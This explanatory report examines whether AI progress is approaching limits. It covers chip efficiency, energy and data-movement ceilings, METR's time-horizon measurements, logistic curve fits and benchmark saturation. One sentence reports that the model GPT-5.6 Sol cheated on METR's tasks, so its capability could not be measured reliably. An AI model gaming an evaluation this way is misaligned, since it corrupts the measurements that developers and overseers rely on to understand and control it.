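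Published estimates of the minimum energy per operation for CMOS differ widely. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that progress is flattening as chips approach a floor of around 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per operation. It cites Ho and colleagues, among others, but their central estimate works out at 0.2 femtojoules for a four-bit operation and 3.4 for a 16-bit one. By the table's figures, Rubin already uses only 50–65 femtojoules per four-bit operation, so a floor of 100 cannot apply to all arithmetic. A forecaster who accepted that floor would have expected four-bit efficiency to stall before Rubin.

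Efficiency could also improve somewhat outside the chip. SemiAnalysis puts the total power use of a B300, including its share of the surrounding equipment, at 1.9 kilowatts, compared with 1.2 kilowatts for the chip alone.

### Forethought's estimate of total headroom

Chips are only one source of AI progress. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates how much further chips, chip production and software together can improve. It measures all three in "effective compute", which counts a tenfold gain in software efficiency as ten times as much hardware.

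| Source of progress | Headroom, in orders of magnitude | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chip technology, present kind | 2 | The CMOS estimate of about 200-fold |
| Chip technology, near Landauer's limit | 6 in total | Physics, plus a guess at bits erased per operation |
| Chip production on Earth | 5 | Available sunlight, plus a guess at AI's share of energy |
| Software | 12 | Comparison with human learning |

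Forethought applies Landauer's limit by reasoning that an eight-bit operation erases at least eight bits, because it takes in two eight-bit numbers and outputs one. Rounding up to ten bits gives a maximum of about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, which is 6.5 orders of magnitude above today's level of about 10¹³. The limit is well established, but no one knows how to build a fast, reliable chip that comes anywhere near it.

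The figure for production is a limit on energy. Forethought assumes that AI's share of the world's electricity could grow 100-fold, from 0.1–0.3% to 10–30%, and that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times the energy people now use. Multiplying these gives a factor of 300,000. Capturing all the sun's output would add another nine orders of magnitude. AI's share has probably grown since the estimate. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the capacity of AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts in late 2025. Running at full power all year, they would use a little under 1% of the world's electricity, so AI's share could grow perhaps 10- to 30-fold instead of 100-fold.

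The software figure has a much weaker basis:

1. A person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP.
2. Forethought guessed that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP. If each operation were as useful as one in a brain, software could improve by at least five orders of magnitude before it learned as efficiently as a person.
3. The brain isn't the best possible learner either. People spend little of their lives studying, and evolution designs blindly. Forethought adds 4–10 orders of magnitude for better data and algorithms.
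4. The total is 9–15, with a midpoint of 12.

Human learning shows that a brain's efficiency is physically possible, which a fitted curve cannot show. But the size of the gap is uncertain. Sharma reports estimates of the brain's computing speed from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. At the low end, 30 years of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, as Forethought assumes. At the high end it takes 10²⁶, and the gap in step 2 shrinks from five orders of magnitude to three. No comparable evidence supports the 4–10 orders added in step 3, so the total of 12 orders is an informed guess rather than a ceiling.

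Adding 6, 5 and 12 gives 23 orders of magnitude of headroom, so physics rules out almost no forecast for the next decade. Forethought calls the work a "rough research note" and says it is "less confident in its methods and conclusions" than usual. It also warns that diminishing returns, regulation or other causes could slow progress long before any physical limit does.

### Data movement

A single training run may face a nearer limit, because thousands of chips have to exchange results as they work. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates how large a run could be if it had to finish within three months.

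Training proceeds in steps. In each step the model processes a batch of tokens and updates its parameters, and the next step needs the updated parameters. Within a step, every layer of the model needs the output of the layer before it. Extra chips can share the work inside a layer, but they cannot start the next layer early. Each operation also has a minimum delay, however little work it involves. This gives a maximum size:

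largest number of parameters = training time × batch size ÷ (80 × layers × delay)

The 80 is the Chinchilla ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter multiplied by four operations per layer, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that the largest model that can be trained in three months, with batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds per operation, has about 400 trillion parameters and takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP to train. Adding chips does not help beyond this limit, known as the "latency wall".

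Efficiency would fall much earlier, at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because chips beyond that point would spend much of their time waiting for data. The H100 reaches this point slightly sooner than the older A100 because its arithmetic speed increased more than the speed of its connections.

Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and estimates that training compute grows roughly fivefold each year. At that rate, training runs would grow from Grok 4's scale to the point of falling efficiency in 2.3 years and to the latency wall in 6.6 years.

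Both limits depend heavily on the assumptions. The compute at the latency wall grows with the square of the batch size, so batches ten times as large would allow a run 100 times as big. Larger batches eventually stop helping a model learn, but researchers don't know exactly at what size. Days before Erdil and Schneider-Joseph published, another team reported that useful batch sizes grow faster than the pair had assumed. According to Epoch AI, this faster growth would move the point of falling efficiency from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. An even more favourable rule, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, would move it to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that rather optimistic.

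Better connections are expected to add two orders of magnitude at most. Light crosses a 300-metre building in 1 microsecond, a small part of the 9-microsecond delay, so the speed of light is not yet the main obstacle. Most of the limit comes from current hardware and training methods, which makes it a conditional ceiling. A single new result shifted it by a factor of about 150. Cost could also stop developers before they reach it. At 2024 rental prices, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars.

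### Electricity supply

Electricity shortages can delay data centres for years, but they don't set a physical ceiling, because companies can build more power stations. In the logistic equation, a shortage lowers the growth rate, r, and leaves the upper limit, K, unchanged.

Epoch AI's 2024 paper *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* forecast single data center sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, enough for training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Spreading a run across many American sites might allow up to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. A developer willing to pay for new power stations could power larger runs by planning three to five years ahead.

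The power supply for AI has grown quickly so far. The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI, which also published an essay in December 2025 arguing that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Individual projects still take time. In April 2026, OpenAI's Stargate programme had 0.3 gigawatts running at its site in Abilene, Texas, out of more than 9 gigawatts planned across the United States by 2029.

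More efficient chips use less electricity for a given amount of computing, but efficiency gains account for only a small part of the recent growth in training compute. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, and chip efficiency about 40% a year. If efficiency stopped improving and developers kept adding chips and power at the same pace, training compute would still grow about 3.6-fold a year for as long as they could pay for it.

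## AI capability scores and fitted ceilings

Chips and electricity limit how much computing AI developers can do, but not what an AI system can achieve with that computing. Nobody has derived a general ceiling on AI capability from physics or mathematics. Some researchers who suspect a plateau have therefore fitted S-curves to test results, most prominently to a score measured in hours.

### METR's time horizon

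METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a skilled person a few seconds, such as picking the shell script from four file names. One of the longer tasks, speeding up a program for testing stock trades, takes 8 hours. Researchers timed professionals completing most of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Each AI agent then attempted each task about eight times.

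METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is h, because the chance of success is one half when t equals h. With a β of 1, the agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h. Kwa and colleagues measured 80% horizons that were 4–6 times shorter than the 50% ones.

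This formula is a logistic curve across tasks and does not describe how h changes over the years. A success rate cannot exceed 100%, but h has no built-in maximum, since a task can always be longer. The value of h rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, doubling every 207 days on average.

### The logistic fit of February 2026

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. They estimated that the curve's inflection point, where the horizon grows fastest in hours per year, was 6 June 2025. If that estimate is right, progress was already slowing when OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025.

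An inflection date also implies an upper limit, because a logistic curve is halfway to its limit at the inflection. Ge and colleagues give no figure for the limit, but METR's data allow a rough estimate. METR's results for o3 range from about 90 to 110 minutes, depending on the version of the analysis, and GPT-5 scored 137 minutes in August 2025. The fitted curve is typically within about 5 minutes of the data, so its value at the inflection in early June should have been between 90 and 137 minutes. Doubling that puts the limit at roughly 3 to 4.6 hours.

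The result depends heavily on fitting raw time instead of its logarithm. The fit minimises the squared error in minutes. A 10% miss on GPT-5 is about 14 minutes, while a 10% miss on GPT-2 is a fifth of a second, so after squaring, the GPT-5 miss counts about 17 million times as much. The newest few models therefore determine almost the whole curve, including where it levels off. METR fits its trend to the logarithm, where equal percentage misses count equally.

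The logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, so their typical errors were about 5 and 18 minutes. But METR had not tried to minimise errors in minutes, and the logistic curve has an extra parameter. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, and that they tested every curve on the same data they had used to fit it.

METR rejects logistic fits for a different reason. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, growth has shown no sign of slowing, and on the early part of a logistic curve small changes in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes". In Wagenvoort's simulations, logistic fits had the same weakness and also tended to put the ceiling too low.

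Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, which has a more plausible mechanism. It treats the time horizon as the product of two technologies:

horizon = constant × base ability × (1 + constant × reasoning ability)

Base ability comes from scaling up models and data. Reasoning ability comes from training models to work through a problem step by step, which OpenAI's o1 introduced in September 2024. Each follows its own logistic curve, with a fitted inflection point of 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this view, reasoning kept the overall trend going after base models had begun to level off, and another breakthrough of similar size would have to come next for the trend to continue.

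They prove that a product of several staggered logistic curves can look exponential for a long time before it flattens. Suppose three technologies each improve by 20% a year. Multiplied together, they give growth of 73% a year, then 44% after one levels off, 20% after the second and none after the third. Combined series for solar cells or wind turbines may look smooth for a similar reason. In this simplified example, percentage growth can only fall, but it appears to have risen after 2023 in METR's data. The fitted model allows for a rise because reasoning is added partway through.

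Ge and colleagues say their goal is to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, "not to establish a rigorous forecast." They think continued exponential growth is also plausible. A version for ICML 2026, *Position*, has a firmer title but the same disclaimer.

### Measurements after the fit

METR has since published horizons well above the implied limit. In January 2026 it moved to a larger set of 228 tasks, so the table gives both values for models that have two.

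| Model | 50% time horizon, old tasks | 50% time horizon, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | about 3 h 30 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | about 5 h 20 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | about 12 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | at least 16 h |

Opus 4.5's score was already slightly above the curve's limit when METR published it on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' paper. That score alone would not have refuted the curve, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

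The new tasks account for part of the later rise. METR (2026) reports that the change raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%, and lowered those of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57%. If the implied limit also rose by 55%, it would be 4.7 to 7.1 hours, which Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview still exceed.

The margin for Opus 4.6 is less secure than it appears in the table. In March, METR corrected an error that had inflated recent horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). The 12 hours for Opus 4.6 includes this correction, but it drops to 7 hours 11 minutes without METR's public tasks, mainly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks.

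Mythos Preview is the stronger counterexample. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for the model, so even the low end is above the adjusted limit, and the predicted plateau at a few hours did not happen.

METR's original exponential was also too low. Doubling every 207 days from GPT-5's 3.5 hours would have given a time horizon of about 8 hours by April 2026. The faster doubling time of 131 days, which METR estimated from models released since 2023, would have given between 12 and 13 hours. Epoch AI tested four capability measures in April 2026, including METR's time horizon, and found that three had accelerated.

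The second model probably also undershot Mythos Preview, because its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. But this model is harder to judge, because the slowdown it predicts comes after METR's last published horizon, from May. In June, METR said it could not produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on tasks.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person that long. A forecaster who saw the published series stop near 16 hours could easily conclude that the trend had ended, when the series stopped because the test can't reliably measure beyond that point.

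*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay from May 2026, ranks the logistic fit first in a mock hall of fame of misjudged S-curves, ahead of forecasts for solar power and birth rates. For trends that nobody understands well, it recommends assuming that they will last about as long again as they have lasted so far. In the usual version of this rule, a trend that has lasted t years has this chance of lasting another s:

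t/(t + s)

The essay dates the AI trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old and gives a 22% chance that it ends within two more years. But the starting date is supposed to be the last time the trend changed. If it changed in 2024, when progress may have accelerated, the chance is 50%. An analyst using this rule doesn't have to invent a ceiling, but still has to choose a starting date.

### What an hour measures

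A fitted ceiling in hours is meaningful only if hours measure difficulty consistently. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In their October 2026 reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship between human time and difficulty from the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks.

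They found that difficulty hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Outside that range, it rises roughly as METR assumed. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On all 12 measures they used, their method was better than the best of METR's simpler methods at predicting results on tasks that were not used to fit it. The gain came mostly from systems of GPT-4's generation, and the methods nearly agree for the strongest systems.

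Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's plot, but they point out that the same relationship may not hold for tasks longer than today's maximum of about 30 hours. If tasks of 30 to 300 hours turned out to be equally hard for AI, a small improvement could multiply the horizon by ten. If difficulty rose steeply instead, the horizon could stall while AI systems kept improving. A bend in the curve would therefore not be enough to tell whether AI progress or task difficulty had changed.

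The human times are also uncertain, especially for long tasks. METR has measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take more than 8 hours and relies on estimates for the others. About 80% of such estimates are within a factor of 4 of the true time. The times also depend on who does the task. In a small experiment by Kwa and colleagues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix software problems as the people who maintained the software.

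Curve-fitting can also give odd results near the limit of what a test can measure. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The better results on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, which moved its midpoint down.

### Tests with a maximum of 100%

Most AI tests report the share of questions answered correctly. Here the ceiling is certain, but it belongs to the test. A simple model of test scores, similar to those that Epoch AI and Nguyen and Fithian use, shows what happens near it:

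score = 1/(1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

Suppose ability rises by 2 units every year, and developers can choose between a test of difficulty 3 and one of difficulty 9.

| Year | Ability | Score on the easier test | Score on the harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 0% |
| 1 | 2 | 27% | 0% |
| 2 | 4 | 73% | 1% |
| 3 | 6 | 95% | 5% |
| 4 | 8 | 99% | 27% |

The score on the easier test follows a logistic curve and has almost stopped rising by year 4, even though ability has grown at a constant rate. Researchers call such a test *saturated* because it can no longer distinguish between strong systems.

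FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics test, saturated within 14 months of its launch. The best score was about 5% at launch in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated after the model solved the last problem no AI had solved.

The two scores come from different sets of problems. The original tier had 50, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) has 43, after a revision that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Errors can also lower the highest achievable score, so if a test has the wrong answer on file for 5 of its 50 problems, a perfect mathematician scores 90%. But the correction is unlikely to explain most of the rise from 5% to 97.6%.

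With headroom of only 1.02, the Tier 4 score can barely improve. This stall was predictable because a percentage can't exceed 100, and it isn't evidence for or against a limit on mathematical ability. A saturated test would look the same whether ability kept growing or stopped the next day.

One way around the 100% limit on test scores is to combine tests of different difficulty. Epoch AI does this in a mathematics index that includes school-competition questions and FrontierMath. The index estimates each model's ability on a common scale with no such limit. It still needs some questions that the best models get wrong in order to measure how strong those models are.

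### Small gains in accuracy and much longer tasks

Progress towards a ceiling on one measure can produce rapid growth on another. Suppose a task consists of n steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is pⁿ. Setting this to one half gives the length of task that the agent completes half the time:

n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p

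| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point but makes the task ten times as long. Near 100%, the task length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

The same progress can therefore look like a plateau on one chart and exponential growth on another. If accuracy follows a logistic curve towards 100%, the error rate eventually shrinks by a constant percentage each year, and the length of task an agent can finish grows exponentially. Applying the headroom test to accuracy would correctly predict that accuracy was about to level off, but would not help anyone work out which jobs an agent could finish.

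Sinha and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. According to Ge and colleagues, the paper separated planning from execution and measured how well models carried out a complex plan they already had. It showed that ever smaller gains in single-step accuracy can compound into exponential growth in task length. This supports the calculation for execution, but in many real projects working out the plan is harder than carrying it out.

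The strong assumption that steps succeed or fail independently implies that an agent's success rate has a half-life, so an agent that completes half of all 100-step tasks would complete a quarter of all 200-step tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) examines this model with METR's data and notes the large gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. If steps were independent and equally accurate on every task, the 50% horizon would be ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.8, or 3.1 times the 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues measured a factor of 4 to 6, so success declines more gradually with task length than this model predicts.

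Real tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern more widely. In their data, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent and their chance of success depended only on the AI system and the task's length.

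If half of all 100-step tasks contain one step that an agent cannot do, its success rate on 100-step tasks cannot exceed 50%, however accurate it becomes on the other steps. The formula would then greatly overstate the benefit of higher average accuracy.

Single-step accuracy can also understate progress, because agents can correct their mistakes. An agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine out of ten errors in time has an effective error rate of 0.1%. It can complete a 693-step task half the time, compared with a 69-step task if it repaired no errors. Kwa and colleagues found signs of this improvement in failed attempts. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4, but only 2 of 32 by o1.

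An accuracy ceiling below 100% could still limit task length. Suppose ambiguous instructions made one step in 1,000 impossible to get right reliably, and the agent could not ask questions or check its work. The length of task it completes 50% of the time could then never exceed 693 steps. Majumdar's ceilings on reliability are of this kind, though the agent could raise them by asking the user a single question.
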